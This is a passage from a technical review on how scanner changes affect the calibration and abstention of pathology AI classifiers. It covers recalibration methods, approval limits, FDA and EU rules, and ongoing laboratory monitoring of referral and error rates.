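Mehrtens and colleagues tried this on tiles from two Camelyon17 centres absent from training. Conformal coverage fell short of its target and recovered after recalibration on 1,000 tiles from the same centres. These tiles were a subset of the shifted images, so they probably came from the same 20 slides as the test tiles, which makes recovery easier than with new patients. According to one published numbering of the centres, both used a 3DHISTECH scanner already in the training data, so the scanner may not have caused the initial shortfall.

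*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated its classifier on 1,000 outside images of blood cells and tested it on another 1,000. Conformal coverage was 90.2% against a target of 90%, and 94.6% against a target of 95%. But at the 95% target, 6.4% of the outside images received more than one label, compared with none of the original test images. Recalibration restored the error limit but didn't make the classifier as useful as it was on familiar images.

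The new slides also have to represent the laboratory's patients. Mehrtens and colleagues showed that changing the proportions of tumour and normal tiles broke the guarantee, even with no new hospital involved. Calibrating each class separately protects against that change, but not against changes within a class, such as a larger share of lobular cancers.

The confidence level determines the minimum number of calibration slides. To drop a label at 99% confidence, the software needs at least 99 calibration slides with that label from the new scanner.

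## Checking and correcting probabilities on each scanner

Resetting the threshold changes how many slides the software refers to a pathologist, but it doesn't correct the probabilities. If a new scanner has changed which slides get uncertain probabilities, no threshold will pick out the right ones to refer. A laboratory should therefore check the probabilities on each scanner and, if they are inaccurate, correct them before setting the threshold.

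### When every log-odds falls by 1

Suppose a new scanner lowers the log-odds of cancer by 1 on every slide. A slide with a cancer probability of 0.95 then falls from log-odds of 2.94 to 1.94, which is a probability of 0.87. A slide with a probability of 0.12 falls to 0.05. If the software answers only when it is at least 90% confident and refers other slides to a pathologist, it calls the first slide positive and refers the second on the original scanner. On the new scanner, it refers the first and calls the second negative, so no pathologist looks at the second slide. As in the earlier examples, the AUC doesn't change.

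In a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 slides, the classifier's probabilities are exactly right on the source scanner, so 12% of the slides assigned a cancer probability of 0.12 contain cancer.

| Slides | Probability, source scanner | Probability, new scanner | Result, source scanner | Result, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.007 | Negative | Negative |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.05 | Referred | Negative |
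| 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Referred | Referred |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.87 | Positive | Referred |

On the source scanner, the software answers 700 slides, misses 10 cancers and raises 10 false alarms, so selective risk is 2.9%. On the new scanner it also answers 700 slides, so monitoring the referral rate would not reveal the problem. But all 700 answers are now negative, and 34 of them are missed cancers, which raises selective risk to 4.9%. Someone would probably notice that positive answers had stopped, but a smaller shift would only make them rarer, which would be harder to notice.

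### Four measures of calibration

To draw a reliability plot, the laboratory sorts its slides into bins by predicted probability of cancer, then plots the share of slides with cancer in each bin against the bin's average prediction. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. On the new scanner in the example, the points for all four bins lie above the diagonal because the software underestimates the chance of cancer.

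Many papers plot accuracy against confidence instead, which makes this kind of shift harder to recognise. The second group would look overconfident (95% confident, 88% right) and the fourth underconfident (87% confident, 95% right), even though the same shift caused both. Both kinds of plot are unreliable where bins contain few slides. If 10% of the slides in a bin should have cancer and the bin holds only 20, the observed share will typically differ from 10% by about 7 percentage points by chance.

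ECE reduces the plot of accuracy against confidence to one number. With nₖ of the n slides in bin k,

ECE = Σ (nₖ ÷ n) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|, summed over the bins

ECE on the new scanner is 5.6 percentage points if each group in the example has its own bin, but only 2.6 with ten bins of equal width. The third and fourth groups then share the bin from 80% to 90%, and the overconfidence of one largely cancels the underconfidence of the other. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, call the need for bins a major limitation of ECE that can also make it sensitive to small test sets. ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, so a laboratory can't use it to determine whether the software is missing cancers or overcalling them.

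The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of cancer and y is 1 if the slide contains cancer and 0 if it doesn't. (Some papers add up the squared errors for both classes, which doubles the score.) If a share q of the slides with prediction p contain cancer, their average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term of the Brier score is uncertainty that recalibration can't remove, and the second is the calibration error. In the example, missed cancers among the answers rise from 10 to 34, but the Brier score rises only from 0.064 to 0.071 because the first term makes up most of it on both scanners.

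The calibration intercept a and slope b come from fitting a line to the log-odds:

log-odds of cancer = a + b · predicted log-odds

*Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) uses this formula to correct predictions of death in intensive care. Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. In the example, a = 1 and b = 1, which identifies the direction and size of the shift. But a straight line can't describe every distortion, and opposite errors in two kinds of tissue can cancel out. The paper avoids part of this problem by fitting the line separately for each diagnosis.

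### Rare disease and answered cases

ECE and the Brier score can look excellent when disease is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 slides contain cancer. Software that gives every slide a probability of 1% has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.0099, yet it can't distinguish slides with cancer from those without. Software that gives every slide 0% does barely worse, with an ECE of 1 percentage point and a Brier score of 0.01. The ten cancer slides can add at most 0.01 to the Brier score, however wrong their probabilities are.

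The intercept doesn't dilute the cancers in this way, but ten cancers are too few to estimate it well. The 95% margin of error is at least ±0.6, so a laboratory could easily miss a shift of 0.5.

On the new scanner in the first example, ECE is 3.0 percentage points among the 700 answered slides, compared with 5.6 among all 1,000, because the worst-calibrated group went to a pathologist. A 3-point gap is still serious at confidence levels this high, because the software's probabilities imply 13 errors among the 700 answers and there are actually 34.

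Checking only the answered slides also misses 200 slides with a 95% chance of cancer that now go to a pathologist unnecessarily. A laboratory should therefore measure calibration on all its test slides, then compare expected and observed errors among the answered ones, separately for positive and negative answers.

Average calibration error can mask larger errors in the cases that most need a referral. *SCALE* (2026), an audit of eight pathology foundation models, found that calibration error concentrates in diagnostically difficult cases.

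### Why temperature scaling can't improve the order of referral

Temperature scaling is the simplest common correction. The developer divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, choosing the value that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled cases. A temperature above 1 lowers the classifier's confidence in its predictions.

With two classes and a decision cut-off of 50%, this can't change which slides the software refers at a given coverage. Let z be the log-odds of cancer. The confidence in the predicted label is

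1 ÷ (1 + e^(−|z|))

Temperature scaling divides every slide's |z| by the same T, so it does not change how the slides rank by confidence. At 80% coverage, the software therefore refers the same fifth of the slides, gives the rest the same labels and makes the same errors.

Correcting the intercept replaces |z| with |z + a|, which can change which slides the software refers first. After the scanner shift, the two slides that began with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.12 have log-odds of 1.94 and −2.99, so the software would refer the first slide before the second. Dividing both log-odds by any temperature T keeps that order. Adding 1 restores the original values of 2.94 and −1.99, so the software would refer the second slide first. At 70% coverage in the invented laboratory, temperature scaling would leave all 34 errors, while adding 1 to the log-odds would reduce them to 20.

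Since bz + a = b(z + a/b), the slope b does not affect the order in which slides are referred as long as it is positive; only a/b matters. The laboratory therefore has to find the log-odds z at which a slide is equally likely to contain cancer or not, and refer the slides closest to that point.

*Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), an audit of cancer survival models, uses Platt scaling, which fits both the slope and the intercept. In one experiment, Platt scaling improved calibration in all three models. The paper notes that it also preserves the ranking of patients. This holds when patients are ranked by risk, but not necessarily when they are ranked by confidence, as in a selective classifier.

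Temperature can change how slides rank by distance from the decision cut-off if the cut-off isn't 50%. With a cut-off of 10%, a slide with a cancer probability of 1.8% is further from the cut-off in log-odds than one with a probability of 27%. A temperature of 2 changes these probabilities to 12% and 38%, which puts the first slide much closer to the cut-off than the second.

Temperature scaling can also change the order in which slides are referred when there are more than two classes. Suppose slide A has probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% for three grades, and slide B has 50%, 50% and 0%. A temperature of 2 lowers A's largest probability to 46% and leaves B's at 50%, so the software refers A first instead of B.

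### A large calibration failure in blood cells

The clearest demonstration that a temperature may not transfer comes from cytology, the study of individual cells, rather than from tissue slides. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 pretrained networks on five types of white blood cell. They trained a simple classifier on each network's features, using images from one device, and applied it unchanged to three other collections, including one of photographs taken with a smartphone on a microscope.

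The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.004 on source images but 0.35 on the three new collections, mostly because the classifiers assigned high probabilities to wrong classes. Fitting a temperature on source images lowered the ECE on the new collections only to 0.32. The classifiers were already well calibrated on source images, so the best temperature was close to 1 and barely changed the probabilities. Fitting the temperature on all the labels from the new collections lowered the ECE to 0.07.

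Sharma and Tapadiva also fitted the temperature on a few labelled target images and tested it on the others:

| Labelled target images | ECE on the other images |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 0.08 |

These small numbers are encouraging, but they are averages over 15 networks and three collections, and any one set of 16 images could give worse results. A temperature is also a single number that corrects general overconfidence, whereas locating a shift between positive and negative predictions on tissue slides may take many more cases.

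Temperature scaling improved the ECE but didn't change the predicted cell types, so the classifiers made as many mistakes as before. Their average Brier score, summed over the five cell types, was 0.783 without correction and 0.597 with the temperature fitted on the target labels. Giving every cell type a probability of 20%, which requires no information about the cell, would score 0.80, only slightly worse than the uncorrected probabilities.

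The collections differ in laboratory, stain and preparation as well as equipment, so the scanner may not have caused the whole failure. Sharma and Tapadiva did not measure abstention. At a fixed threshold, lower confidence would send more of the wrong answers to a person, but their results don't show whether the classifiers would refer the misclassified cells first.

### Choosing a calibration method in advance

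Roschewitz and colleagues compared ways of calibrating 420 image classifiers across eight tasks. The tasks include mammograms from different scanners and the Camelyon lymph-node tiles, which the researchers describe as differing in staining. The comparison is relevant to whether a developer could use source images to find a method that will still work on a new scanner.

Adding a few unrelated images to the calibration set was the most effective strategy for single networks. The researchers used photographs of textures, which belong to none of the classes. A correction fitted to the mixture has to lower the classifier's confidence on the unrelated images, and this also made it less overconfident on shifted images. More specialised methods did not reliably do better than simple ones when both used the unrelated images. The improvement often came with poorer calibration on familiar images.

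On a two-class task with a 50% cut-off, adding texture images to the data used to fit temperature scaling changes only the temperature. This may make a reported probability of 95% more accurate, but cases are still referred in the same order.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images. The best approach for ensembles was to calibrate each network without the texture images, then average the networks' predictions. Calibrating first can change the order of referral even with two classes, because lowering one network's confidence gives it less influence on the average. Networks fine-tuned from foundation models were also better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, whichever calibration method the team used.

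In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) had less success finding a method that transfers. They tested vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and tissue images. For each model, they ranked seven calibration methods by ECE, first on familiar data and then on data from elsewhere. They compared the two rankings using Kendall correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

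Across 30 comparisons, the average correlation was −0.06. None was significantly positive, but with only seven methods a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the average is more informative. The best method on familiar data was a poor predictor of the best one elsewhere, and no method was reliable in both settings.

In both benchmarks, good calibration on source images is weak evidence of good calibration on a new scanner. The benchmarks score methods by the quality of their probabilities, not by the errors left after abstention, so the results don't show which method is best for choosing referrals. A developer would do better to compare methods by holding out each source scanner in turn.

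### Recalibrating on local slides

A laboratory can correct the image, the features or the final probabilities. The corrections differ greatly in the data they need:

| Correction | What it needs | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating probabilities | Diagnosed slides from the new scanner | ECE |
| Colour normalisation | Reference images, and sometimes many unlabelled local slides | Sensitivity, specificity, grading, reliability plots |
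| Physical colour calibration | A reference slide scanned on each device | The same |
| Scanner-consistent training | Usually paired rescans during development | AUC, agreement between scanners |
| Feature correction | Paired rescans during development, then one scan per slide | Distance between features |

No study appears to have measured how any of these corrections changes selective risk at a given coverage on a new scanner. The closest evidence is from conformal prediction on images of white blood cells, where recalibration brought the error rate back within its limit but left some images with more than one label.

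Recalibrating the probabilities is the most direct correction, because the laboratory fits it to its own diagnoses. The number of slides depends on how much each one reveals about the intercept. With the slope fixed at 1, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 ÷ √Σ p(1 − p), summed over the slides

where p is the corrected probability of cancer. In the invented laboratory, p(1 − p) averages 0.064. About 240 diagnosed slides would therefore locate the intercept to within ±0.5, and about 950 to within ±0.25. Estimating the slope as well would take more.

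Slides with intermediate probabilities are the most informative. The 100 slides at 0.40 contribute more than twice as much to the estimate as the 500 slides at 0.02. A laboratory could save work by having pathologists diagnose mainly slides with intermediate probabilities, but it would then have to assume that the shift is the same on slides with probabilities near 0 or 1, which include all the slides the classifier answers automatically.

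Adding extra cancers to the sample also raises the intercept. If half of the calibration slides contain cancer but only a fifth of routine slides do, the fitted intercept is too high by ln 4, or 1.39, which is more than the scanner shift in the example. The laboratory has to subtract the excess or weight the slides to match its routine cases.

If the software is well calibrated on the old scanner, a laboratory can estimate the correction for the new one without diagnoses by scanning the same slides on both. It calculates each slide's log-odds on both scanners and averages the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, 50 slides are enough to estimate the average shift to within ±0.14. Using diagnoses for 50 slides scanned only on the new device would leave a margin of ±1.1. With the paired scans, the laboratory can also check whether the shift varies between kinds of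 tissue, in which case one intercept won't correct it. No published study appears to have tested this method with a selective classifier.

### Correcting the colours

Colour correction adjusts the image before it reaches the classifier. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners for Robust Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Cancer Diagnosis* (Ji, Salmon and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods. It is the journal version of the prostate study in which colour correction greatly raised sensitivity in Stavanger.

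Physical calibration used a slide with patches of known colour, scanned on each of four scanners. The slide's manufacturer calculated a colour profile from each scan to convert that scanner's images to a common standard. The Macenko method estimates the colours of the two stains in each slide and maps them to reference colours. The third method, a cycle-GAN, is a network that learns to convert one site's images to the style of another's. It learned from 368 unlabelled slides in Stavanger but only 30 in Aarhus.

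| Correction | Sensitivity, Stavanger | Specificity, Stavanger | Agreement on grade (kappa), Aarhus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 99.7% | 0.423 |
| Physical calibration | 90.4% | 95.9% | 0.452 |
| Macenko | 37.8% | 95.4% | 0.408 |
| Cycle-GAN | 96.8% | 88.2% | 0.368 |

The Macenko method made the software miss even more cancers in Stavanger. The cycle-GAN did well there, but with little training data it gave the worst grading in Aarhus. Such networks can also alter the apparent shape of the tissue. Physical calibration gave the most consistent results of the three and needs no patient slides from the new laboratory, but the reference slide lasts only 100 uses or 12 months.

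As in the earlier version, the correction helped mainly by improving calibration. The AUC in Stavanger hardly changed, at 0.982 without correction and 0.976 with it in the journal version, the reverse of the earlier figures. Moving probabilities back towards the right side of the cut-off could also improve the order of referral, but Ji and colleagues did not test abstention.

These results don't show that a laboratory can just switch on a colour profile, because the researchers retrained the software for each method, using training images corrected in the same way. They also tried the profile that the Aperio AT2's manufacturer embeds in its files. This gave worse results than no correction, possibly because the other scanners had no such profile, so the correction changed only the training images.

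### Training for consistency

Developers can also train the software to ignore differences between scanners. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni and colleagues put a small network between the foundation model and the classifier that predicts EGFR mutations. A training penalty called ScanGen makes the features of the same specimen more similar across scanners and those of different specimens on the same scanner less similar. They used 54 rescanned specimens for this training step and tested on 224 others.

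The spread of the log-odds across scanners, relative to their mean, fell for all five foundation models. It dropped from 0.39 to 0.12 with Phikon but only from 0.45 to 0.41 with Gigapath. The AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.03.

These gains come from training on all six test scanners. When the team used only three in training, the relative spread across the six still improved by 27%. Mixing manufacturers helped more than using two similar Leica scanners. The team did not measure calibration or abstention, and the relative spread is not a substitute for measuring either. For example, doubling every log-odds would leave the relative spread unchanged but could make the software badly overconfident.

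*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* gives a reason to check calibration even after a model has been made more robust to scanner differences. Its method, SPECTRA, fine-tunes the foundation model itself on PLISM tiles from five scanners and ten stains. After this training, all seven models matched tiles across held-out scanners more than 99% of the time, and their average AUC rose on a separate set of 38 slide-level tasks. But average ECE on tile classification also rose for four of the seven, and for three of them the change was larger than the variation between training runs. Much of the increase was on one breast cancer collection. The calibration tests didn't use paired rescans, so they don't show how calibration changed on a new scanner.

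A developer without rescans can imitate them by changing the colours and contrast of training images. *SCORPION* did this and penalised the network for outlining the original and the altered copy differently. The best version raised average agreement between scanners from 84.9% to 90.3%, and agreement for the worst pair from 75.6% to 85.4%. The task was outlining tissue, and the paper did not assess confidence.

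### Correcting the features

Hou and Huang leave the foundation model unchanged and correct its output. Their method, SLIDERULER, corrects one region of a slide at a time, using other regions of the same slide as controls. For each control, it finds similar regions in a collection from the source scanner, ignoring the features that vary most between scanners. The typical difference between the controls and their matches indicates how the scanner has affected the slide's image. A formula learned from paired rescans converts this difference into a correction for the region. After training, the method needs only one scan of each new slide.

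On the SCORPION slides, the correction reduced the average distance between features from the target and source scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%. When the researchers excluded the test scanner from all fitting, the reductions were 26% for one foundation model and 16% for the other. A simpler correction learned from the same rescans reduced the distance more for the first model, but it also moved more regions further from their source features.

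Shorter distances don't guarantee better predictions, because the correction could remove information about disease along with the traces of the scanner. Hou and Huang acknowledge that their results don't establish that predictions remain accurate after the correction. They had no diagnoses for these slides, so they could not measure calibration or abstention. Their method includes an optional safety check for whether to apply a correction, but with so few slides, no correction on SCORPION passed it.

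Some feature corrections need only unlabelled local images, but these can correct for a change of patients as if it were a change of scanner. The simplest version shifts and rescales the local features to a standard mean and spread. Sharma and Tapadiva found that this helped when the cell types were evenly mixed, but lowered the average F1 score by 0.07 to 0.08 when neutrophils dominated, as they often do in real blood. A laboratory where most slides are benign could have the same problem.

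Their alternative groups the cells by predicted type and gives each type equal weight in the average. It raised F1 in all 18 combinations of collection and cell mix, by 0.06 on average. Combined with the source temperature, it lowered ECE from 0.35 to 0.25, still well above the 0.07 they reached with target labels.

### Setting the threshold after a correction

Every correction changes the confidence scores, so an old threshold no longer selects the same slides. With a temperature of 2, for example, a slide needs an original confidence of 98.8% to reach 90% after scaling. A laboratory that kept its 90% threshold would refer every slide that used to score between 90% and 98.8%, even though the order of the slides had not changed.

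A laboratory that set its threshold by how it weighs errors against referrals can keep that threshold if the corrected probabilities are calibrated. A laboratory that set it to reach a certain coverage or selective risk has to choose it again. Conformal p-values also need new calibration scores, because the correction changes the old ones.

Corrections can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Ji and colleagues tested physical colour calibration with software based on the foundation model UNI. In Stavanger, specificity rose from 67% to 85%, but sensitivity fell from 96.8% to 91.2%. This amounts to about 108 fewer slides with false alarms and 14 more with missed cancers. Whether this is an improvement depends on the harm of each error. A laboratory that looked only at agreement on grade, which rose from 0.547 to 0.670, would miss the fall in sensitivity.

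The slides used to check the threshold should come from different patients than those used to fit the correction, because a correction usually looks best on the slides used to fit it. With 640 diagnosed slides, a laboratory like the one in the example could use 240 to estimate the intercept and the other 400 to check the error rate at the new threshold.

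## Approving the system for a laboratory and watching it in use

After correcting the probabilities and resetting the threshold, a laboratory still has to decide whether the software is safe enough to classify slides on its own. The laboratory should write down what counts as a pass before seeing any results, because people who have already paid for a scanner can easily persuade themselves that a slightly worse result is good enough.

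### Limits agreed in advance

Missed disease, false alarms and referrals each need their own limit. These limits are invented for a laboratory that reads 400 prostate slides a week, a fifth of them with cancer:

| Measure on the new scanner | Accept if |
|---|---|
| Missed cancers among answered cancers | 95% upper limit is at most 1% |
| False alarms among answered slides without cancer | At most 3% |
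| Referred slides | Between 15% and 25% |
| Patients with at least one referred slide | At most 60% |
| Cancers found by software and pathologist together | No fewer than pathologists find alone |

The first limit, on the error rate, applies to the upper end of the confidence interval, so a classifier can't pass just because it happened to make no errors on a small test. The referral rate has a lower limit as well as an upper one because an overconfident classifier refers too few slides.

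Counting patients as well as slides can change the decision. In January 2025 the FDA cleared Galen Second Read, software that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies that a pathologist has called benign (FDA, 2025). Its specificity was 91.6% per slide but only 46.9% per patient, so more than half of the patients without cancer had at least one slide flagged. Referrals also accumulate. If a classifier refers each slide with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, the chance that a patient with ten slides has at least one referral is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Referrals usually cluster in the same patients, so the real figure would be lower, but the classifier may still save much less of a pathologist's time than a coverage of 80% suggests.

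### Rescans, then silent running

The test starts with paired rescans of slides with known diagnoses, plus repeated scans on a single scanner for comparison.

Paige Prostate, software that marks the spot on a biopsy most likely to contain cancer, was tested on repeated scans from one scanner and on scans from three different scanners. According to Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a copy of the FDA's 2021 decision summary, the software was right on all three scans for 32 of 36 benign slides when one scanner made every scan, and for 30 of the 36 when three scanners made one scan each. Most of the false alarms therefore had little to do with switching scanners. On each of the 35 slides with cancer, the software was right on all three scanners.

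The next step is silent running, in which the software processes every new slide but nobody treating patients sees its output. Campanella and colleagues ran their New York trial of EAGLE, the lung cancer software, this way. Silent running can reveal problems that archived slides don't, such as a new batch of stain, a different mix of patients or files that fail to transfer. It also shows how much the referral rate normally varies from week to week.

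In the invented laboratory, 80 slides a week contain cancer. If the software answers on 60 of them, the laboratory needs five weeks to collect 300 cancer slides with answers, which is enough to meet the first limit if the software misses none. Pathologists read every slide as usual during this time, but they can overlook the same small tumours as the software, so another pathologist should review all disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

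If the software fails, the pattern of errors suggests what to do:

- Recalibrate if the log-odds have moved by about the same amount on every slide, then repeat the test on other patients. The laboratory may need the manufacturer for this, since products such as Paige Prostate are locked.
- Restrict the software if its errors are confined to cases that staff can identify before it runs, such as biopsies from patients who have already had treatment. "Not for lobular cancer" is not a usable restriction, because nobody knows which slides show lobular cancer until someone has diagnosed them.
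- Refuse it if confident errors occur without a clear pattern, or if software and pathologist together find fewer cancers than pathologists do alone.

A test can also be inconclusive. If the software misses none of 100 cancers for which it gives an answer, the upper limit on its miss rate is still 3%, so the laboratory should continue silent running up to a total it set beforehand.

### Do pathologists read the referred slides correctly?

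Estimates of the combined performance of software and people often assume that the two work well together. Olsson and colleagues calculated that the AUC for detecting prostate cancer would rise from 99.7% with their software alone to 99.9% if experts took over the biopsies it flagged as unreliable. The calculation assumes expert-level accuracy on those biopsies.

Real pathologists may do worse, because slides that software cannot classify confidently can also divide experts. Olsson and colleagues tested their software on 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently. At a confidence level of 80%, it gave a single correct grade for only 33% of them. When it gave several grades, it typically gave two, and its label sets covered 83% of the specialists' individual votes. The specialists' grades therefore varied about as widely as those in the software's label sets, so the final grade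 of a referred biopsy could depend on who reads it.

The Galen reader study shows how pathologists respond when software flags slides for a second look. Twelve pathologists at four sites read 772 slides, with three readers per slide. About half of the slides showed cancer or suspicious glands. The pathologists read the slides once without the software and once with it, two weeks apart. With the software, they made their own diagnosis before looking at the slides it flagged. Sensitivity rose from 90.5% to 93.9%, but specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%.

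The change varied greatly between pathologists:

| Pathologist | Missed positive slides corrected | Correct benign readings changed to positive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 83 |
| 7 | 10 of 13 | 8 of 89 |
| 12 | 8 of 9 | 11 of 86 |
| All twelve | 41 of 113 | 36 of 1,027 |

Pathologist 12 corrected nearly all the missed slides but also accepted many false alarms, which looks like over-reliance. Pathologist 4 never changed a diagnosis. A laboratory with only a few pathologists could see either pattern, so it should measure how its own staff respond.

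The FDA summary doesn't include the number of missed slides the software flagged. In a separate study of 347 patients with an initial benign diagnosis, Galen flagged 81% of positive slides. If it did equally well on the 113 missed slides, it flagged about 92 of them, and the pathologists rejected more than half of those correct warnings.

In Paige's reader study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, and the software raised their average sensitivity by 7.3 percentage points without a significant change in specificity.

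In both studies pathologists read every slide, so neither tested a selective classifier. Each product is limited to one scanner model, so the results don't show how pathologists would respond to software on an unfamiliar scanner. The Galen summary gives no reading times, and referred slides could take longer than average to read.

Referral also changes the mix of slides that pathologists see. In the earlier example, 30% of the 1,000 biopsies contained cancer, but 75% of the 200 referred biopsies did. Pathologists who get used to finding cancer that often might start to overcall it. A laboratory can check for this by mixing some slides the software answered in with the referred ones. It should also hide the software's tentative answer until the pathologist has recorded a diagnosis.

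### What American authorisations allow

The US federal regulation *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* (eCFR) covers software that helps a pathologist reach a diagnosis. The label must describe the software as an adjunct and tell users to evaluate the whole slide in the standard way. A selective classifier that issues diagnoses without a pathologist falls outside this description. The FDA's clearance of Galen also excludes using it to rule out cancer. An American laboratory could use this kind of software as a second reader, but the label wouldn't support leaving slides unread because the software had classified them.

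The label must also name the scanners the software needs:

| Product | Authorised | Permitted scanners | Precision study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | September 2021 | Philips Ultra Fast Scanner | 71 slides, three scanners |
| Galen Second Read | January 2025 | Philips Ultra Fast Scanner | 77 slides, three scanners |
| ArteraAI Prostate | July 2025 | Philips Ultra Fast Scanner, others under an approved plan | 52 samples, three sites |
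| ArteraAI Breast | May 2026 | Philips Ultra Fast Scanner, Leica Aperio GT450 DX, others under an approved plan | 50 samples, three sites |

The two ArteraAI products estimate the risk that a known cancer will spread and come under a closely related rule.

A scanner's brand does not show whether a product covers that scanner. The FDA lists Philips's SG20, SG60 and SG300 scanners separately from the Ultra Fast Scanner, and none of these four authorisations mentions the SG models.

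Paige trained its Paige Prostate software on 33,543 images from an Aperio AT2 scanner, but the FDA authorised it only for the Philips scanner. In the accuracy study, which used a single Philips scanner, sensitivity was 94.5% and specificity 94.0%. The Philips wasn't entirely new to the developers, who had used rescans from it as a test set during development. Innolitics' copy attributes the 25 false alarms to blur, pen marks and other artefacts, which are good reasons for a selective classifier to abstain.

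Galen already has a simple form of abstention. It measures how much tissue a slide contains and how much of it is out of focus, and gives no cancer score if either figure is outside a set range. The summary doesn't report how often this happens.

The rule requires manufacturers to measure how much results vary within and between scanners. However, Galen's three scanners were all the same Philips model, so a product can meet this requirement without anyone trying it on a different scanner model.

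The company behind ArteraAI Breast scanned the same samples on two scanner models, a Philips and a Leica. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* analyses the scanners separately and finds little variation on either. But it appears to list the samples in the same order for both, so the results can be compared sample by sample. Three of the 50 samples (6%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 17%) changed their usual risk group between scanners. One went from low on the Philips to high on the Leica, and two went from high to low. Scores averaged 1.4 points higher on the Philips, and one sample scored 39.7 there but 31.0 on the Leica.

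Moving a patient to a different risk group could affect their treatment. Among the validation patients, 1.4% of those in the upper part of the low-risk group had distant metastases within five years, compared with 6.6% of those in the lower part of the high-risk group. The summary breaks these risks down by race and treatment but not by scanner.

Scanners of the same model can give different results in different laboratories. One sample near the cut-off was classified as low-risk on all five Philips scans at one site and high-risk on all five at another.

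### Adding a scanner, and what the rules leave out

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In its order for ArteraAI Prostate, the FDA (2025) approved an alternative, a predetermined change control plan, under which the company can add scanners that the FDA has cleared. ArteraAI Breast has a similar plan. For each new scanner, the company must repeat the validation it did for the Philips scanner, meet the agreed criteria and update the label. A laboratory can't add a scanner to the label by running its own tests.

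The American rule requires a summary of performance broken down by scanning equipment "as applicable", and suggests the usual measures, such as sensitivity and specificity. It doesn't require abstention rates or calibration by scanner. The ArteraAI Prostate order lists "failure to provide a result" among the risks to health but doesn't require the company to report how often that happens on each scanner.

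The European Union's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which has applied since May 2022, requires manufacturers to demonstrate a product's analytical and clinical performance and to keep monitoring it after sale. The EU is also phasing in its AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems include human oversight and declared levels of accuracy. Both laws cover a wide range of products, and neither prescribes abstention or calibration tests for individual slide scanners.

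Professional guidance on scanners mostly concerns human readers. The College of American Pathologists recommends that a laboratory validate slide scanning on at least 60 cases. The same pathologist reads each case on glass and on screen at least two weeks apart, and the laboratory investigates if agreement is below 95%. This procedure doesn't test whether software can diagnose from the images. Sixty cases would also be too few for a selective classifier, since one that answered all 60 correctly could still have an error rate of almost 5%.

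### Watching the referral rate

Once the software is in use, the referral rate is the easiest warning sign to monitor because it requires no diagnoses. If the usual rate is 20% and the laboratory scans 400 slides a week, the standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) = 0.02

Three standard errors on either side give limits of 14% and 26%, or 56 and 104 slides. Chance alone would take the rate outside these limits in roughly one week in 400.

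This assumes that slides are independent. With ten slides per patient and a correlation of 0.2 between referrals from the same patient, the variance is 2.8 times as large, and the limits widen to about 10% and 30%. The laboratory can avoid guessing the correlation by setting the limits from the weekly variation it saw during silent running.

The chart detects large changes quickly. Scanner A in the earlier example raised referrals to 55%, which would trigger an alarm in the first week. Scanner B lowered them to 12%, and the narrower limits would catch this in the first week nearly 90% of the time. But if the rate fell only to 17%, the chance of an alarm would be about 5% a week, and the change could go unnoticed for months.

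Some harmful changes don't affect the referral rate, such as the shift of 1 in the log-odds described earlier, which eliminated the positive answers. The laboratory should therefore chart positive answers, negative answers and referrals separately for each scanner.

A set of reference slides provides a check that doesn't depend on which patients arrive. Staff can rescan the same 50 glass slides every month and compare the log-odds with those from the approval test. A change in the average suggests that the scanner or the software has changed, although stains fading over the years can also shift it, so the laboratory will eventually have to replace the set.

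### Re-reading the answered slides

When the classifier is confidently wrong and doesn't abstain, only a fresh diagnosis can reveal the error. Each week, the laboratory should draw a random sample of the slides the classifier answered and have a pathologist read them without seeing its answers. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction e of the slides it answers, a sample of n slides will include at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

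| True error rate | Chance that 100 re-reads include an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99% |
| 2% | 87% |
| 1% | 63% |

These figures assume that the pathologist recognises every error. If the scanner is suspect, the pathologist should examine the glass slide under a microscope, because a blurred scan could mislead the pathologist as well as the software.

If the laboratory has accepted an error rate of 2%, it should expect about two errors in every 100 re-reads, so one error isn't necessarily a reason to stop. A better rule is to suspend automatic answers when an audit of 100 re-reads finds six or more errors. This would cause a false alarm in only 1.5% of audits if the true rate were 2%, and would catch the problem 90% of the time at scanner B's rate of 9%.

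At 400 slides a week, the classifier would give about 32 wrong answers a week on slides from scanner B, or nearly 130 in the month it takes to collect 100 re-reads at 25 a week. It therefore makes sense to do the first 100 re-reads in the first week and slow down later. It also makes sense to use most of the re-reads on negative answers, since doctors may notice a false positive when they plan treatment, but nobody has a reason to look again at a slide labelled benign.

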